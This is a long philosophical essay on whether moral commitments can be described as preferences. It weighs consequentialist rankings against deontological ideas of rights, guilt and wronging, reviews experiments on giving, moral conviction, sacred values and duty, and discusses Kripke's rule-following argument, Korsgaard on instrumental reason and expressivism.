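Muñoz thinks the idea that we may always produce the best outcome seemed so compelling because we picture an action as a way of making things happen. If that is all an action is, only its results could make it wrong. We abandon this picture once we say that killing is worse than letting die even when the results are the same.

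To show that different acts can have the same outcome, Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people disappear by willing it. In one case, five people are about to disappear, and the villain can save them only by making a sixth person disappear. In another, all six are about to disappear, and he can save either the five or the one. In both cases he saves the five and the sixth disappears. Anyone who thinks he acted worse in the first case must think that an action's results aren't all that matters about it. She then has no obvious grounds for denying that some reasons are based on an existing promise or right rather than a future result. For example, Ana can return the book because she promised to, without aiming to increase the number of kept promises.

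This is a serious problem for Portmore, who wants to keep what was attractive about consequentialism, but someone who uses a ranking only as a calculating device can ignore it.

### Wrong because it ranks low, or low because it is wrong

A defender of the trust theory says that signing is wrong because it misleads people. If she makes a ranking, she puts signing near the bottom because it is wrong. A consequentialist reverses the explanation and says that signing is wrong because its outcome ranks low. We can't combine these explanations, because the result would be circular.

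A consequentialist can build her ranking out of verdicts without falling into this circle. A doctor infers a fever from a thermometer reading, although the fever explains the reading. Similarly, a consequentialist can treat our verdicts as evidence of how good outcomes are, and hold that the goodness of the outcomes explains the verdicts. But then she has to believe in the ranking itself, including its stranger parts. Today's ranking ruled out Ana's killing the messenger by giving a killing she commits today ten times the weight of one she commits tomorrow. It is much easier to believe that Ana must spare the messenger than that waiting a day makes a killing so much less bad.

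A modeller can say that her ranking was never meant to explain anything. A ranking may be all we need to predict what followers of a moral theory will do, or to check whether a plan complies with it, just as a tide table is useful to a sailor although it leaves out the moon. But to predict the tides in a harbour that isn't in the table, we have to know something about what causes them. Similarly, to extend Ana's ranking to the file that nobody will open, we have to know why she shouldn't sign. She also needs her reasons to persuade the client or find out whether she is mistaken.

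### The person who is wronged

When Ana lends Lena the car that she also promised to Marc, Marc has a complaint that a passer-by doesn't have, even if the passer-by cares just as much about promises. Marc, unlike the passer-by, could also have released Ana from her promise.

A modeller can include both facts in the outcomes. She can rank "breaks a promise to Marc without his consent" low and "lends Lena the car with Marc's consent" high, and so get every verdict about the car right. But in the ranking, Marc's consent is just another fact that affects what Ana may do, in the same way that heavy rain could affect whether she has to return a book today. The ranking leaves out that Ana owes it to Marc to keep her promise.

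Frances Kamm thinks that bans on harming people rest on a status everyone has, which she calls inviolability. Schroeder points out that we can respect or violate this status, but nothing we do can change whether someone has it. We can rank violations as very bad, but that isn't the same as recognising a status that makes them wrong.

Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, finds a similar loss in some theories of tort law, which lets people sue those who have wrongfully injured them. On these theories, the law exists to put a price on harmful conduct and so encourage people to behave in socially useful ways. Suppose the lift falls and injures a resident, and Ana has to pay 50,000 euros. If she expected to pay that much, she had the same incentive to be careful whether the money goes to the resident or to the treasury. But the resident could reasonably object if it went to the treasury.

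A ranking of engineers' options is enough for a legislator who wants to estimate how many false certificates engineers will sign. But a judge deciding who is entitled to compensation needs to know whom the engineer wronged, which the ranking doesn't show. The trust theory implies that Ana wronged the people who relied on her, while the integrity theory implies only that she betrayed her own standards, even if other people got hurt.

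### Guilt and disappointment

Ana may be disappointed to get vanilla if the café has run out of strawberry, but if she signs a false certificate, she should feel guilty, and other people may blame her. Signing ranks lower than vanilla, but that alone doesn't explain the difference. Even if lending Lena the car was the best thing Ana could do, she still owes Marc an apology.

Schroeder gives the example of a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many deontologists would say she acts wrongly, even though the result is better than if she had respected those wishes. A ranking that matches their verdicts has to put her act below every permissible one, and may put it beside the act of someone who gives slightly less to charity than he should. Yet the parents may have a right to an apology, and we can be glad the children are safe while thinking she should answer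 for what she did. Schroeder suggests that acts like hers may need separate treatment in theories of punishment and forgiveness.

A modeller could keep two rankings, one for how good an act's results are and one for whether it breaks a moral constraint. The doctor's act would rank high on results and low on constraints, which would distinguish it from a stingy donation. The logician Paul McNamara, whose system ranks possible worlds in a single order of moral acceptability, briefly considers using two rankings. A second ranking would help us identify acts like the doctor's, but we would still need to explain why those acts call for an apology.

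If we only want to predict whether people will break rules, we can treat guilt as a feeling they want to avoid. If Ana would pay 20,000 euros to avoid a year of feeling guilty, we can predict that she will turn down 5,000 euros to do something that would make her feel that way. But this treats guilt as only an unpleasant feeling, like a headache. Muñoz makes a related point about resentment, which he describes as a response to a felt wrong. If a despot offered you a fortune to resent a friend for giving you a lovely present, you might have a reason to try to become resentful, but your friend would not have wronged you. Similarly, a pill could stop Ana from feeling guilty about the certificate without making what she did any less wrong.

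## How people behave when a choice is moral: the experiments

Both sides of the dispute about preference make claims about behaviour that experiments can test, although experiments can't settle whether Ana ought to feel guilty. Defenders of the single vocabulary expect moral choices to be consistent enough to fit in a ranking. Critics expect people to treat a moral concern differently from an equally strong liking, to refuse certain trades whatever they are offered, and to regard moral claims as more than reports of taste. Economists and psychologists have tested all of these expectations, and the results give some support to each side.

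### Giving at different prices

If generosity is part of a person's ranking, she should respond consistently when the cost of being generous changes. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested this on 176 students from economics courses. Each student divided tokens between herself and another student she couldn't identify, in eight rounds with different terms (eleven in the last session). In one round she had 40 tokens, worth three points each if she kept them and one point each if she passed them on. In another, a token was worth one point to her and three to the other student. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round.

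GARP is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a consistency condition similar to the one in Samuelson's theory. Suppose Ana had taken part and made these choices:

| Value of a token | Tokens kept | Tokens passed | Ana's points | Other student's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 if kept, 1 if passed | 5 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| 1 if kept, 3 if passed | 35 | 5 | 35 | 15 |

In the first round, she could have given herself 35 points and the other student 15, with 13 tokens left over to give either of them more. Instead, she gave herself 15 and the other student 35. In the second round, she could have chosen that same split and had 13 tokens left over, but she gave herself 35 and the other student 15. If extra points are always an improvement, no ranking of the outcomes fits both choices.

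Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the axioms, and for 14 of these an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violation. Three had serious violations. The test was not easy to pass by luck. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 students who chose at random, and 78 per cent of them failed with eight rounds and 95 per cent with eleven.

The students were consistent in different ways. Forty kept everything, 25 always gave both people equal points, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. The others fell in between. In her review of the study, the economist Catherine Eckel concludes that giving responds to its price and to how much people have, much as purchases do. She adds that researchers have since used the method many times.

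This is strong evidence that unselfish choices can be consistent enough for a utility function to describe. But it doesn't show why the students gave. The function that fits the 25 students who divided the points equally values each outcome at the smaller of the two people's points. It fits a student who enjoys equality just as well as one who thinks she has a duty to share equally.

A utility function can also represent spite. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller gave students fixed numbers of points and let them choose what each point was worth, from nothing to ten cents. A student with 10 points, facing someone with 130, could lower the value, giving up some of her own money to make the other person poorer. About 23 per cent had preferences of this kind. So consistency doesn't distinguish moral motives from others. The sums were also small, and nobody had to do anything she thought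 wrong. Ana would easily pass a consistency test about false certificates by refusing every time.

### Moral conviction with strength held constant

The psychologist Linda Skitka says that moral convictions are more than strong opinions. Researchers can test this by asking people how strong an attitude is and how much it rests on moral conviction, and then checking whether the second answer predicts anything that the first doesn't.

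*Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others* (Bauman and Helzer, 2023) describes a 2005 study by Skitka, Bauman and Sargis. Students came to the laboratory expecting to get to know another student. The experimenter told each of them that the other student was strongly in favour of abortion rights, and took them to a room where a jacket and a book bag lay on a chair. He acted surprised that nobody was there, asked the participant to take a chair from a stack against the wall, and went off to look for the missing student. When he came back, he measured the distance between the two chairs.

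Students who opposed abortion sat further away the more they connected their view with their moral beliefs, while students who supported abortion rights sat closer the more they did so. These results remained after the researchers controlled for the strength of each student's attitude, which they had measured in class at the start of the semester.

The same team found a similar pattern in surveys about abortion, capital punishment, marijuana, nuclear power and issues participants named themselves. People with more moral conviction about an issue were less comfortable with anyone who disagreed, even as their shopkeeper or doctor. This held after the researchers controlled for how extreme, important and central the attitude was, and for several individual differences. In 2008, Wright and colleagues replicated the chair result and found similar effects when the other student opposed abortion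 and when they tested other issues.

Luttrell and Togans (2021) illustrate the difference with two people who have a negative attitude to eating meat, one because she thinks meat production is immoral and the other because she dislikes the taste. They cite evidence that people who see a moral basis for their attitude are less willing to compromise and feel more animosity towards those who disagree.

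These findings support the critics' claim that strength isn't the whole difference, but researchers can't assign moral convictions at random, so people who have them may differ in other ways. Questions about strength also measure it imperfectly, so answers to the question about morality may reflect some of the strength that the other questions missed. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) partly addresses this second problem. It reports that strength and moral conviction sometimes have opposite relationships with the same variable, which would be hard to explain if conviction were just strength.

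Researchers also think of moral conviction as a matter of degree. They usually measure it by asking people how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". A person's answer helps predict how far she will distance herself from people who disagree, even after accounting for whether she calls the issue moral. Convictions can also grow over time. Fifty or sixty years ago most people saw smoking as a matter of taste, but many now see it as a moral matter.

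That makes it harder to draw a sharp boundary between tastes and commitments. Conviction can still be distinct from strength, though, because a separate quality can have its own degrees, as coffee can be more or less sweet at any temperature.

An economist can accept all of these results. The student chooses where to put a chair, and a total comparative evaluation of the possible places would include her moral view of the person she expects to meet. To predict her choice, the economist has to know whether her attitude is moral and how strong it is. Putting both in one ranking is consistent with the findings.

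### Taboo trade-offs and protected values

Critics also expect people to refuse some exchanges altogether. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied *taboo trade-offs*, in which someone gives up a sacred value for something ordinary, usually money. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) summarizes the laboratory work on these trade-offs, most of which used North American students and unrealistic hypothetical cases. People tended to react to taboo trade-offs with outrage, but could accept giving up one sacred value for another. Their commitments were also fairly easy to modify, so some researchers called such values "pseudosacred", meaning that people will find a way to compromise once the consequences of refusing are bad enough.

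*Accounting for Some of the Flexiblity of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2007) describes Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca's research on *protected values*. Someone has a protected value about endangered species if she thinks that causing an extinction is impermissible whatever the benefits. People with such values are more likely than others to say that making five species extinct is no worse than making one extinct.

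Ilana Ritov and Baron described a river where 20 species of fish would die unless someone opened a dam, but opening it would kill two other species downstream. Some people refused to open the dam, and some would have refused even if opening it would kill only one species. People with a protected value were more likely to answer this way.

The people who refused may have been following a rule against killing species, even to prevent more species from dying. This would explain why someone who cares a great deal about fish would give an answer that lets fewer of them survive. A theorist can represent this rule in the same way as a ban on killing one hostage to save two, by giving special weight to the deaths the agent causes. Some may also have doubted that the 20 species would die, a possibility that colleagues of Bartels were investigating.

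Bartels argues that moral choices are less rigid than this research suggests. In two of his studies, he varied what people paid attention to and how they represented the problem. These changes affected people's choices more when moral values were involved than when they weren't. He suggests that people who care deeply about both rules and consequences can easily be led to give more weight to either. Someone may be quite certain that extinctions are wrong and still change her mind about the dam when the experimenter describes the choice differently.

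His results are a problem both for the idea that moral concerns always carry a very large but finite weight and for the idea that they always work like unbreakable rules. If Ana's answer about the dam depended on how someone described the fish, she would have no single ranking for either side to interpret, at least until she had thought about it longer.

### When money makes an offer worse

The laboratory studies mostly asked people with little at stake about imaginary sacrifices. Ginges and colleagues instead surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast these randomly chosen participants with the American students in earlier research, who had volunteered.

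Everyone in the study opposed compromise on the issue in question. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify it, and the researchers called these participants *moral absolutists*. They made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees.

Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. In one experiment, the settlers' versions were these:

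| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank, and there are two states |
| With an incentive | The same, and the United States pays Israel a billion dollars a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

Settlers and students who were not absolutists behaved as economists would expect. They reacted with less outrage to the deal with the incentive than to the basic deal, and supported violent opposition to it less. Absolutists in both groups reacted with more outrage to the deal with the incentive and supported violence more, as did absolutists among the refugees. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with settlers, where the incentive was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of war or terrorism, so it was not just a reaction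 to cash.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters. They didn't make participants noticeably more confident that a deal would succeed. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, made a similar point to Ginges and colleagues in 2006, saying that Israel should first apologise for the events of 1948 and that talks about the right of return could follow.

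Scott Atran (Library of Social Science, 2016) reports that material offers can also backfire with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. This extends the finding to more conflicts, but it comes from the same research group, so it isn't an independent replication.

The deal seemed worse to the absolutists when money was added. This is hard to explain if a sacred value is merely a very strong liking, because a billion dollars, even if it was far too little to accept, should still have made the deal slightly less bad. Lexical priority doesn't explain it either, since money would still improve a deal that was otherwise the same. If the absolutists had an exclusionary reason to ignore the money, or if their commitment silenced it, the deals with and without money should have seemed equally bad.

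A better explanation is that the money changes what the participants would be doing. Giving up land for peace is a concession, but giving it up for a billion dollars a year looks like a sale. Ana might similarly be more offended by a client who offered her money for a false certificate than by one who begged her for it as a favour. A theorist can put this into a ranking by treating a concession and a sale as different options, just as she distinguished the last apple from one of two. The ranking for an absolutist settler would then be

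keeping the land ≻ conceding it ≻ selling it

This preserves the broad sense of "preference", but someone who knew only how strongly the settler wanted to keep the land could not have predicted it.

The experiment also did not measure choice, since no participant compared two versions of a deal or had the power to accept one. A person can be angrier about an offer that includes money and still take the money if the land is lost anyway. The researchers assigned the deals at random but not the convictions, so absolutists and others may have differed in other ways too. The study therefore provides good evidence that money can inflame a dispute about sacred values, but weaker evidence about how absolutists would rank the deals if they had to choose.

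### Whether people take moral claims for facts

In 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley investigated whether people treat moral claims like a preference for vanilla, which few would call mistaken. Participants classified claims, including moral ones about robbery, discrimination and firing into a crowd, as true, false or matters of opinion. Goodwin and Darley concluded that people consider moral beliefs almost as objective as scientific ones, and more objective than preferences or social conventions.

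In a commentary called *Not as distinct as you think*, Theriault and Young raise two objections. The first is that many psychologists average the answers to a few claims and draw conclusions about morality in general, though strictly their conclusions apply only to the claims they used. Researchers have to allow for the possibility that other people would have answered differently, and they should make the same allowance for other claims. Nearly everyone condemns firing into a crowd, so that example may tell us little about how people regard the claim that eating meat is wrong.

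Their second objection is that a choice between "true", "false" and "opinion" makes the categories look more separate than they are. Someone who thinks a moral claim is partly factual and partly a matter of attitude cannot say so.

In a 2017 study, Theriault, Young and their colleagues let people give mixed answers. Participants read moral claims, facts and preferences, and rated from 1 to 7 how far each was "about facts", "about preferences" and "about morality". They rated the moral claims as significantly more about preferences than about facts. This was true of both the 24 claims the researchers had written and the 22 they had adapted from an existing questionnaire. The researchers also scanned people's brains as they read. Moral claims produced widespread activity in regions associated with thinking about other people's minds, and this overlapped with the activity for preferences but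 not for facts.

Skitka and colleagues report a result that seems to suggest the opposite. Scott Morgan and Skitka asked people about issues such as gun control and immigration, and found that those with more moral conviction were more likely to see their own position as objectively true. Across 21 issues from three studies, moral conviction had a correlation of 0.50 with perceived objectivity and 0.44 with the belief that a position applies to everyone, everywhere (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

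But the two results are compatible, because one is about averages and the other about differences between people. Suppose three friends rate the claim that eating meat is wrong:

| | Moral conviction (1 to 5) | "About facts" (1 to 7) | "About preferences" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Marc | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Lena | 1 | 2 | 5 |

All three think the claim is more about preferences than facts, but the stronger their moral conviction, the more factual they think it is. Theriault and Young accept that people often experience moral demands as coming from outside themselves, and that some claims seem more objective than others.

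It's also unclear what people mean when they rate a moral claim as "about preferences". They could mean that it is like a taste in ice cream, that it expresses what someone wants to happen, or only that people disagree about it and no measurement could settle the matter. Only the first would suggest that they see morality as a preference in the narrow sense. The brain scans don't remove this ambiguity, because we have to think about Lena to understand either that she likes vanilla or that she deserves an apology, whereas many facts aren't about anybody.

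The critics' claim that moral concerns can be supported or challenged with reasons is compatible with either result, because people can be wrong about what kind of claim they are making. Economists also can't use perceived objectivity to decide what to leave out of a ranking in the broad sense. Ana's ranking already depends on the state of the brakes, which she regards as a matter of fact, and on the taste of strawberries, which she doesn't.

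### Decisions that may go into the shredder

In *Social preferences or sacred values*, Chen and Schonger (2022) designed an experiment that could separate people who care about what their decision brings about from people who care about the decision itself, which none of the experiments above does directly. They asked people how much of a sum of money they would give to charity, and varied the probability that the decision would be carried out.

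Suppose Ana has 20 francs and writes down a donation of d francs. With probability p, the experimenters carry out her decision. Otherwise they destroy it unread and donate an amount k that they fixed beforehand. If Ana cares only about outcomes, and u(x, y) is the utility of her keeping x francs while the charity gets y, then her expected utility is

p × u(20 − d, d) + (1 − p) × u(20 − k, k)

Her choice of d affects only the first part, which counts for less as p falls. But if p falls by half, the expected benefit and the expected cost of giving one more franc both fall by half, so she should write down the same amount whether p is 90 per cent or 1 per cent. Chen and Schonger prove that this holds beyond expected utility theory, for anyone who prefers one gamble to another whenever it shifts probability from worse outcomes to better ones.

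Someone who cares first about duty won't change her decision either. If she thinks she ought to write down 8 francs, she writes 8 whatever the probability.

People change their decisions only if they care about both and trade one off against the other. Suppose Ana thinks that 8 francs is the right amount to write down. Writing d francs troubles her conscience by (8 − d)²/8 units, even if the experimenters then destroy the paper. Each franc she actually loses costs her one unit, and to keep the example simple, she doesn't care what the charity does with the money. Her expected cost is

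pd + (8 − d)²/8

which is lowest when d = 8 − 4p. If the experimenters are certain to carry out her decision, she writes down 4 francs, but if the chance is only one in four, she writes down 7. Writing down any given amount would trouble her conscience equally at either probability, but at the lower one each extra franc costs her less on average, so doing the right thing has become cheaper.

Chen and Schonger ran the experiment in Zurich with 264 people aged 18 to 30, most of whom had 20 francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. Each participant sealed a decision in an envelope, and a spin of a 16-number wheel determined whether the experimenters opened or shredded it. The chance of opening was either 3 in 16 or 15 in 16. Participants had already seen the shredder at work and the inside of its bin, so they knew nobody would read a shredded decision.

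The experimenters could analyse only the 71 envelopes they opened. On average, people gave 25 per cent of their money when their decision was likely to count and 38 per cent when it wasn't. The evidence is weak because there were so few decisions. In a regression, the effect of the probability that a decision would count was significant only at the 10 per cent level, though a comparison of medians was significant at 5 per cent.

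In a larger online experiment, 902 participants could give part of a 50-cent bonus to the Red Cross. Those whose decisions were certain to count gave 18 per cent of it, and those whose decisions had a 1 per cent chance of counting gave 27 per cent. The difference was significant at the 5 per cent level, but it explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in what people gave. The experimenters could see every decision, including those they didn't carry out, so some people may have wanted to look generous.

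Chen and Schonger considered two other explanations. The first is that people wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average. If so, they should give more as p falls when the fixed donation is zero, but less when it is the whole sum. In Zurich, people gave more as p fell in both cases. The second is that people didn't bother to think when their decision was unlikely to matter, and fell back on a generous habit. But they spent about as long deciding at low probabilities as at high ones.

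A harder explanation to exclude is that people like to think well of themselves. Someone who writes down a generous figure, knowing the envelope will probably be shredded, can feel generous at little expected cost. Chen and Schonger distinguish this motive from duty because it concerns self-image, but it could produce the same figures. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that people care about something besides the money and where it goes than evidence that they care about duty.

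If the effect is real, it bears on the other experiments too. Andreoni and Miller carried out only one of each student's eight or eleven rounds, and Chen and Schonger argue that paying for a randomly chosen decision can make people look more generous than they would be otherwise. The choices about peace deals and opening a dam were hypothetical, and people may be more faithful to their principles in a survey than in a real negotiation. Chen and Schonger cite an earlier study of bone marrow registers that found a similar pattern. People from ethnic groups whose members were more likely to be called on to donate were less likely to sign up. But those people chose whether to join and could change their minds later, so other differences between the groups might explain the pattern.

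Although their title contrasts social preferences with sacred values, Chen and Schonger model duty as a preference. In their theory, a purely dutiful person ranks her options lexically, by the decision first and the outcome second. They considered treating duty as a limit on what a person can choose, like a budget, but nobody can observe such a limit directly, and it would not fit people who trade duty off against money. So even a perfect version of their experiment would show only that a person's ranking has to include what she decides as well as what happens, not that duty lies outside her preferences in the broad sense.

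The design also can't identify the people who interest the critics most. Someone who cares only about duty and someone who cares only about outcomes both write down the same amount at every probability above zero. They differ only when p is zero, where the person who cares about duty still writes down what she thinks she ought to give, while the person who cares about outcomes has no reason to choose one figure over another. But the experimenters can't observe this difference, because at that probability they shred every envelope unread. If they read the decisions first, the decisions would have a consequence.

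## Whether natural or behavioural terms can state a moral commitment

Suppose we knew the decisions shredded in Zurich, every other choice Ana makes or would make, everything she feels and every fact about the lift. Could we then say, in those terms alone, that she is committed to not signing false certificates, and that she is right? Some philosophers have tried to do this using facts about behaviour, some using attitudes such as disapproval, and some using *natural facts*, which are roughly those that observation and the sciences can establish.

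### What Ana would do and what her rule requires

If Ana follows a rule against false certificates, a behaviourist will say that she has a disposition to refuse them, much as a glass has a disposition to break. The best-known argument against this view is in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which develops remarks by Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke's main example comes from arithmetic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it in detail.

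Suppose Ana has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because she has always meant *quus* by "plus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Kripke admits that the suggestion is crazy. But it fits every sum Ana has ever done, so if she meant plus all along, some fact about her must make that true.

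Perhaps she meant plus because she was disposed to say 125. Kripke raises three problems for this answer:

- Dispositions run out. Some numbers are so long that Ana would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them, but "plus" still has a right answer for them.
- People can be disposed to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions fix what he means, he means some other function and his answer is correct.
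- Dispositions concern what Ana *will* say. If she means plus, it doesn't follow that she will say 125, since she may be tired. It follows that she *should* say it, if she wants to keep to what she meant.

Simon Blackburn doubts that dispositions are finite. A glass on Earth would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before anyone could get it there. Similarly, Ana would add enormous numbers correctly if she could carry on as she does with small ones. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Ana would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that she is therefore a potential world champion.

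The problem of mistakes is the most pressing one for moral rules. When Ana signed a false certificate at the end of a fourteen-hour day, she was disposed to sign it. If her commitment is only a pattern in what she is disposed to do, it includes an exception for long days, so her signature complied with it and she has no reason to be horrified the next morning.

In 2020, Jared Warren offered a reply that would help her. He considers only what people would do in normal situations, when nothing such as alcohol, exhaustion or a bad hangover interferes with their thinking. Someone means plus if, in those situations, she has a stable disposition to answer with the sum, so that errors become a smaller and smaller share of her answers as she does more additions. On this account, the late-night signature isn't evidence about Ana's commitment.

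Critics object that someone who gives the sum whenever she is clear-headed could still mean another function and be wrong each time. Warren could exclude this by adding that in normal situations she means plus, but that is what he was trying to explain. The objection sounds far-fetched for sums, but much less so for moral commitments. Two lift inspectors might be strict everywhere except in the poorest district, where both, sober and well rested, sign whatever the landlord puts in front of them. One thinks poor tenants don't matter. The other sincerely believes all tenants have the same claim to a safe lift, and has never noticed what she does. They behave the same way, but only the second inspector is breaking her own rule.

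A dispositionalist's best reply is to consider more than what the inspectors sign. If somebody showed them their files, the second would be ashamed and go back to check the lifts, while the first would shrug. So perhaps a commitment is partly a disposition to correct oneself. This distinguishes the two inspectors and would be enough for most practical purposes. But people can also be disposed to correct themselves wrongly. Huckleberry Finn reproached himself for helping Jim, and a clever landlord might make the second inspector feel silly for having gone back. We have to know what her rule requires before we can say which of her reactions corrects a mistake and which is another mistake.

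David Lewis suggested that some rules are better candidates than others because they are more natural. Adding treats all numbers the same way, while "quadding" treats large numbers differently from small ones. A rule against false certificates is likewise more natural than one with an exception for the poorest district. But the first inspector does follow the less natural rule, and we know this from what he thinks about poor tenants.

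Philosophers still dispute whether meaning is normative in Kripke's sense. It is correct to call a postbox in the United States blue and incorrect to call a ripe tomato blue. Some philosophers say that this settles only which remarks are true, and that people *ought* to speak correctly only if they have a further reason, such as a duty not to mislead. *Going on as one ought* lists Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi among those who deny that meaning is normative. It lists John McDowell and Robert Brandom among those who think the normativity of meaning rules out a reduction to natural facts, while Allan Gibbard and Ralph Wedgwood think it is compatible with such a reduction.

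Those who deny that meaning is normative may well be right, but a behavioural account of Ana's commitment would still fail. Her rule states what she ought to do, whether or not the meaning of "certificate" is normative.

Kripke's argument also doesn't separate commitments from tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that desires have conditions of satisfaction too. A desire for one brand of cigar is satisfied only by that brand, just as only some answers accord with "plus". If dispositions can't fix what Ana's rule requires, they probably can't fix what would satisfy her wish for strawberry either. But if Ana absent-mindedly takes vanilla, she only fails to get what she wanted, whereas if she breaks her rule, she does something she ought not to do.

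### A norm that nobody could break

Some economists and philosophers think that a rational person maximises the satisfaction of her own desires. They often add that this principle needs no defence, because people follow it whenever they think clearly. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) argues that the second claim undermines the first.

She begins with a man who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar because he thinks it is vodka. He is mistaken about what is in the glass but not irrational, since his behaviour makes sense given what he believes. Another man is addicted to heroin and uses it although it is ruining his life. A theorist who thinks that people always pursue their own satisfaction has to treat the addict like the man with the vinegar. Either the addict doesn't "really" want a life without heroin, or he has miscalculated what the drug will do to him. On either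 account, he hasn't knowingly failed to pursue what he wants.

The theorist can explain anything anyone does in the same two ways. But then nobody can ever break the principle in their own judgment, so Korsgaard concludes that it only describes how certain beliefs affect people and isn't a norm. On this view, telling a friend that he ought to see a dentist is a prediction, like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. We could perhaps also predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticised, but that wouldn't make it rational to do so.

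Her own view is that principles of reason are like rules of grammar, which describe how people construct English sentences but which a speaker can still break. Willing an end, unlike wanting it, commits a person to action, because to will an end is to set oneself to bring it about. If Ana wills that the lift be inspected by Friday, and the only way to inspect it is to climb the shaft, she is committed to climbing. If she stays in the office on Friday, she may still have set herself to get the lift inspected and failed to do it.

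Broad preference has the same feature when economists assume that people always choose what they rank highest. If whatever Ana does shows what she preferred, she cannot fail to act on her preferences, and "do what you prefer" is not advice. This is not an objection to Hausman, who uses the assumption to explain choices rather than to guide them, but it applies to anyone who uses the same ranking both to explain what Ana does and to certify that it was rational.

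A defender could point out that people do break some rules of preference theory, such as transitivity. This is a good answer only if the theorist doesn't redescribe the options whenever someone breaks a rule.

Korsgaard also thinks the word "preference" makes this confusion easier. It can mean a ranking of desires by their strength, which is a psychological fact, or a ranking by which of them a person has most reason to satisfy, which is a normative claim. People can switch from one meaning to the other without noticing. She would rather they said "desires" when that is what they mean.

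Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* defends David Hume's view that reason by itself commands nothing. Hume's opponents argue that even his followers accept one command of reason, which is to take the means to their ends. This command doesn't come from anyone's desires, they say, so Hume's followers have no principled ground for rejecting other commands, including moral ones. Finlay replies that Hume's followers should reject this command too. He argues that no version of it is both possible to break and reasonable to expect people to follow.

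The command to take the means to one's ends is hard to state. If a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it, reason surely doesn't command him to steal. Commanding people either to take the means or to give up the end doesn't work either. Someone might value world peace and believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. She should not start killing, and it would be unreasonable to insist that she stop valuing peace. Finlay concludes that the command must concern what people will, not what they desire or value. Philosophers then have to explain what willing is. If it is simply deciding, the decision may be over long before the time comes to act. If it is trying to bring something about, then Ana, who decided on Monday to climb the shaft on Friday, does not yet will the climb on Tuesday.

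If Finlay is right, Hume's followers can meet Korsgaard's challenge by giving up the norm that she says they can't explain. Their position would be consistent but very modest. They explain "ought" by how a person's desires relate to the facts, so they can tell Ana that she ought to refuse, given what she cares about. But they can't tell the client that he ought to care about the brakes if none of his desires gives him a reason to.

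In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard criticised the rationalist tradition for failing to explain how the principle of taking the means to one's ends can motivate anyone, and the empiricist tradition for failing to explain how it can guide anyone. She argued that the principle's authority has to come from the person's own autonomy, and that nobody is required to take the means to her ends unless some ends are themselves required. This last claim, the most ambitious, would make the theory of rational choice depend on something like morality.

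### Which attitude a moral judgement expresses

Other philosophers agree with Hume that motivation comes from desires and similar states, but they start with what Ana is doing when she says "signing would be wrong" instead of trying to reduce her commitment to a pattern in her behaviour. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer argued that "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the person stole it, and that "wrongly" adds disapproval, much as a tone of horror would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, philosophers of this kind think that moral sentences typically express attitudes closer to desire or disapproval than to belief. This view is usually called *expressivism*.

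Shiller's *The Problem of Other Attitudes* explains that expressivists ask what it is to *judge* that an act is wrong, rather than what it is for an act to be wrong. They expect the answer to tell us what we need to know about morality.

Expressivism explains why moral judgements move people. In *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, Björnsson and McPherson use an analogy from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper fills a trolley from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. If the detective's list doesn't match the trolley, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper has to change what is in the trolley. Beliefs resemble the detective's list, and desires resemble the shopper's. An expressivist thinks that Ana's judgement about signing is fundamentally like the shopper's list.

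But a taste for strawberry is also like the shopper's list, so the forum's complaint about ice cream and gas chambers arises again. Philosophers call this the *moral attitude problem*, the problem of saying which attitude makes a judgement a moral one. For example, a football fan who boos her own team for playing badly expresses a negative attitude, but she doesn't disagree with someone who says the team is morally blameless.

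Suppose Lena hates hearing vibrato in Bach. She turns down work with cellists who use it, and she is cross with listeners who don't mind it. A good theory should explain why she isn't making a moral judgement.

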